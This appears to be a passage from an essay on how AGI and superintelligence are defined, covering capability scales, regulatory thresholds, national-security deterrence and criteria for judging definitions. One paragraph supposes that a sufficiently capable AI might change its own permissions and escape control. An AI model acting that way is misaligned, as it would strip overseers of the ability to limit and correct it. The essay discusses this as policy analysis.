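A single scale makes forecasting easier, which is one reason to keep it. Analysts can plot one index over time and extend the trend, but with four properties they would need four trends and some idea of how the properties affect each other. Efficacy and autonomy also depend partly on what customers and managers decide, and those decisions are harder to extrapolate than test scores.

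A scale also allows simple thresholds. A company can usually tell in advance whether a training run will exceed a fixed amount of computation, and an inspector can check. If a rule depended on authority and accountability, the company would not know its duties until it had customers, and those duties could change whenever a customer reorganised its staff. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel emphasise that a system's profile changes when someone gives it new tools or a new job. The chat assistant could become the coding agent in an afternoon, with no new model to test. A regulator who acts before release therefore has to rely on what stays the same, which is mostly the model's abilities.

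The strongest reason to keep a single capability scale is that control may fail above some level of capability, as people who consider superintelligence uncontrollable expect. Near that level, capability would be the most important thing to watch. A low autonomy rating would be falsely reassuring, because it reflects what people allow a system to do, and a sufficiently capable system might be able to change its own permissions.

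However, nobody knows whether this level exists or where it is. It could also move as overseers get better tools, so a fixed point on the scale might be too strict in one decade and too lax in the next. Well below that level, the scale is little help in choosing between two systems that have similar scores but very different jobs.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider the term "superintelligence" useful, but not the term "AGI". They define superintelligence in the usual way and discuss it mainly as a national security issue. If one country builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, every other country is in danger. If the country keeps control, its rivals are still in danger, because it could use the system to dominate them. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of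 sabotage to deter countries from trying to build a superintelligence, much as nuclear weapons deter attack.

Capability therefore matters more than controllability to a rival government. That is a good argument for a capability scale in this setting, though it does not show that the scale captures control. It also does not settle how advanced a project must be before rivals should act. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting such thresholds among the problems that technical work alone cannot solve.

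The top of the scale may also be clearer than the middle. An AI with uneven abilities will pass the human level in mathematics years before it does in, say, managing a building site, so people can argue for a long time about whether it is an AGI. They would have less to argue about if it were vastly better than humans at nearly everything. Even so, Hendrycks led the work on the ten-part AGI score later in 2025, which suggests he thought the term "AGI" worth making precise.

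### What the term AGI hides

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the term AGI was more useful when AGI was further away. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, she calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between definitions hardly mattered when every version was decades off, just as a traveller leaving Tokyo can say she is flying to Paris but needs to give the taxi driver an address once she lands. A LessWrong post of the same name quotes Toner's explanation of what changed. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but its abilities are so uneven that it probably won't.

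Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound nearly the same. The surveys predate the latest advances, but the 69-year gap comes from the wording of the question.

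Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a more political objection in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who say they are working towards AGI may want quite different things. They also argue that calling AGI a technical milestone hides choices about which abilities are valuable and who will benefit, and they want researchers to name their specific goals instead. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor add that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses, policymakers and safety researchers would have no reason to do anything differently. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, is more relaxed about the word. In *Do we already have AGI?*, he treats definitions as tools for picking out important concepts and says anyone who wants to call Claude Opus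 4.6 an AGI may do so.

Commercial interests can also shape how AGI is defined. According to Aguirre's essay, leaked documents reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. An accountant could check that threshold, but it doesn't measure intelligence or control.

Aguilera Briones offers a way to judge definitions. The test is whether independent people could use a definition to settle if a system qualifies. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

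- whether people can turn it into a test that a system could fail
- whether it requires breadth
- whether it is explicit about autonomy
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as the average adult or an expert
- whether results stay comparable over time

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine the ratings into a total because that would hide the disagreements the method is meant to reveal.

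None of the definitions tested got the top rating on every criterion. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rated high on breadth and explicitness about autonomy, and partial on the other criteria. The ten-part score rated high on everything except autonomy and stability over time. OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, rated partial throughout. Aguilera Briones was the only rater, so it is not yet clear whether others would give the same ratings.

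Microsoft's humanist superintelligence would probably do badly on the first criterion, because Suleyman requires a system to remain subordinate forever but gives no test that a system could fail today. Another finding of the audit would be that Microsoft wrote the definition and would presumably announce its own success. But none of the five criteria covers whether people can stop a system, so a definition could meet all five and still provide no information about control.

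Aguilera Briones accepts that other purposes need other standards. A forecaster wants a definition tied to a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor legal test. Someone trying to prevent a disaster wants an early warning and can tolerate false alarms. A capability threshold suits both fairly well. The coding agent's manager has a different problem, because she has to decide tonight whether the agent may change the payroll system while she sleeps.
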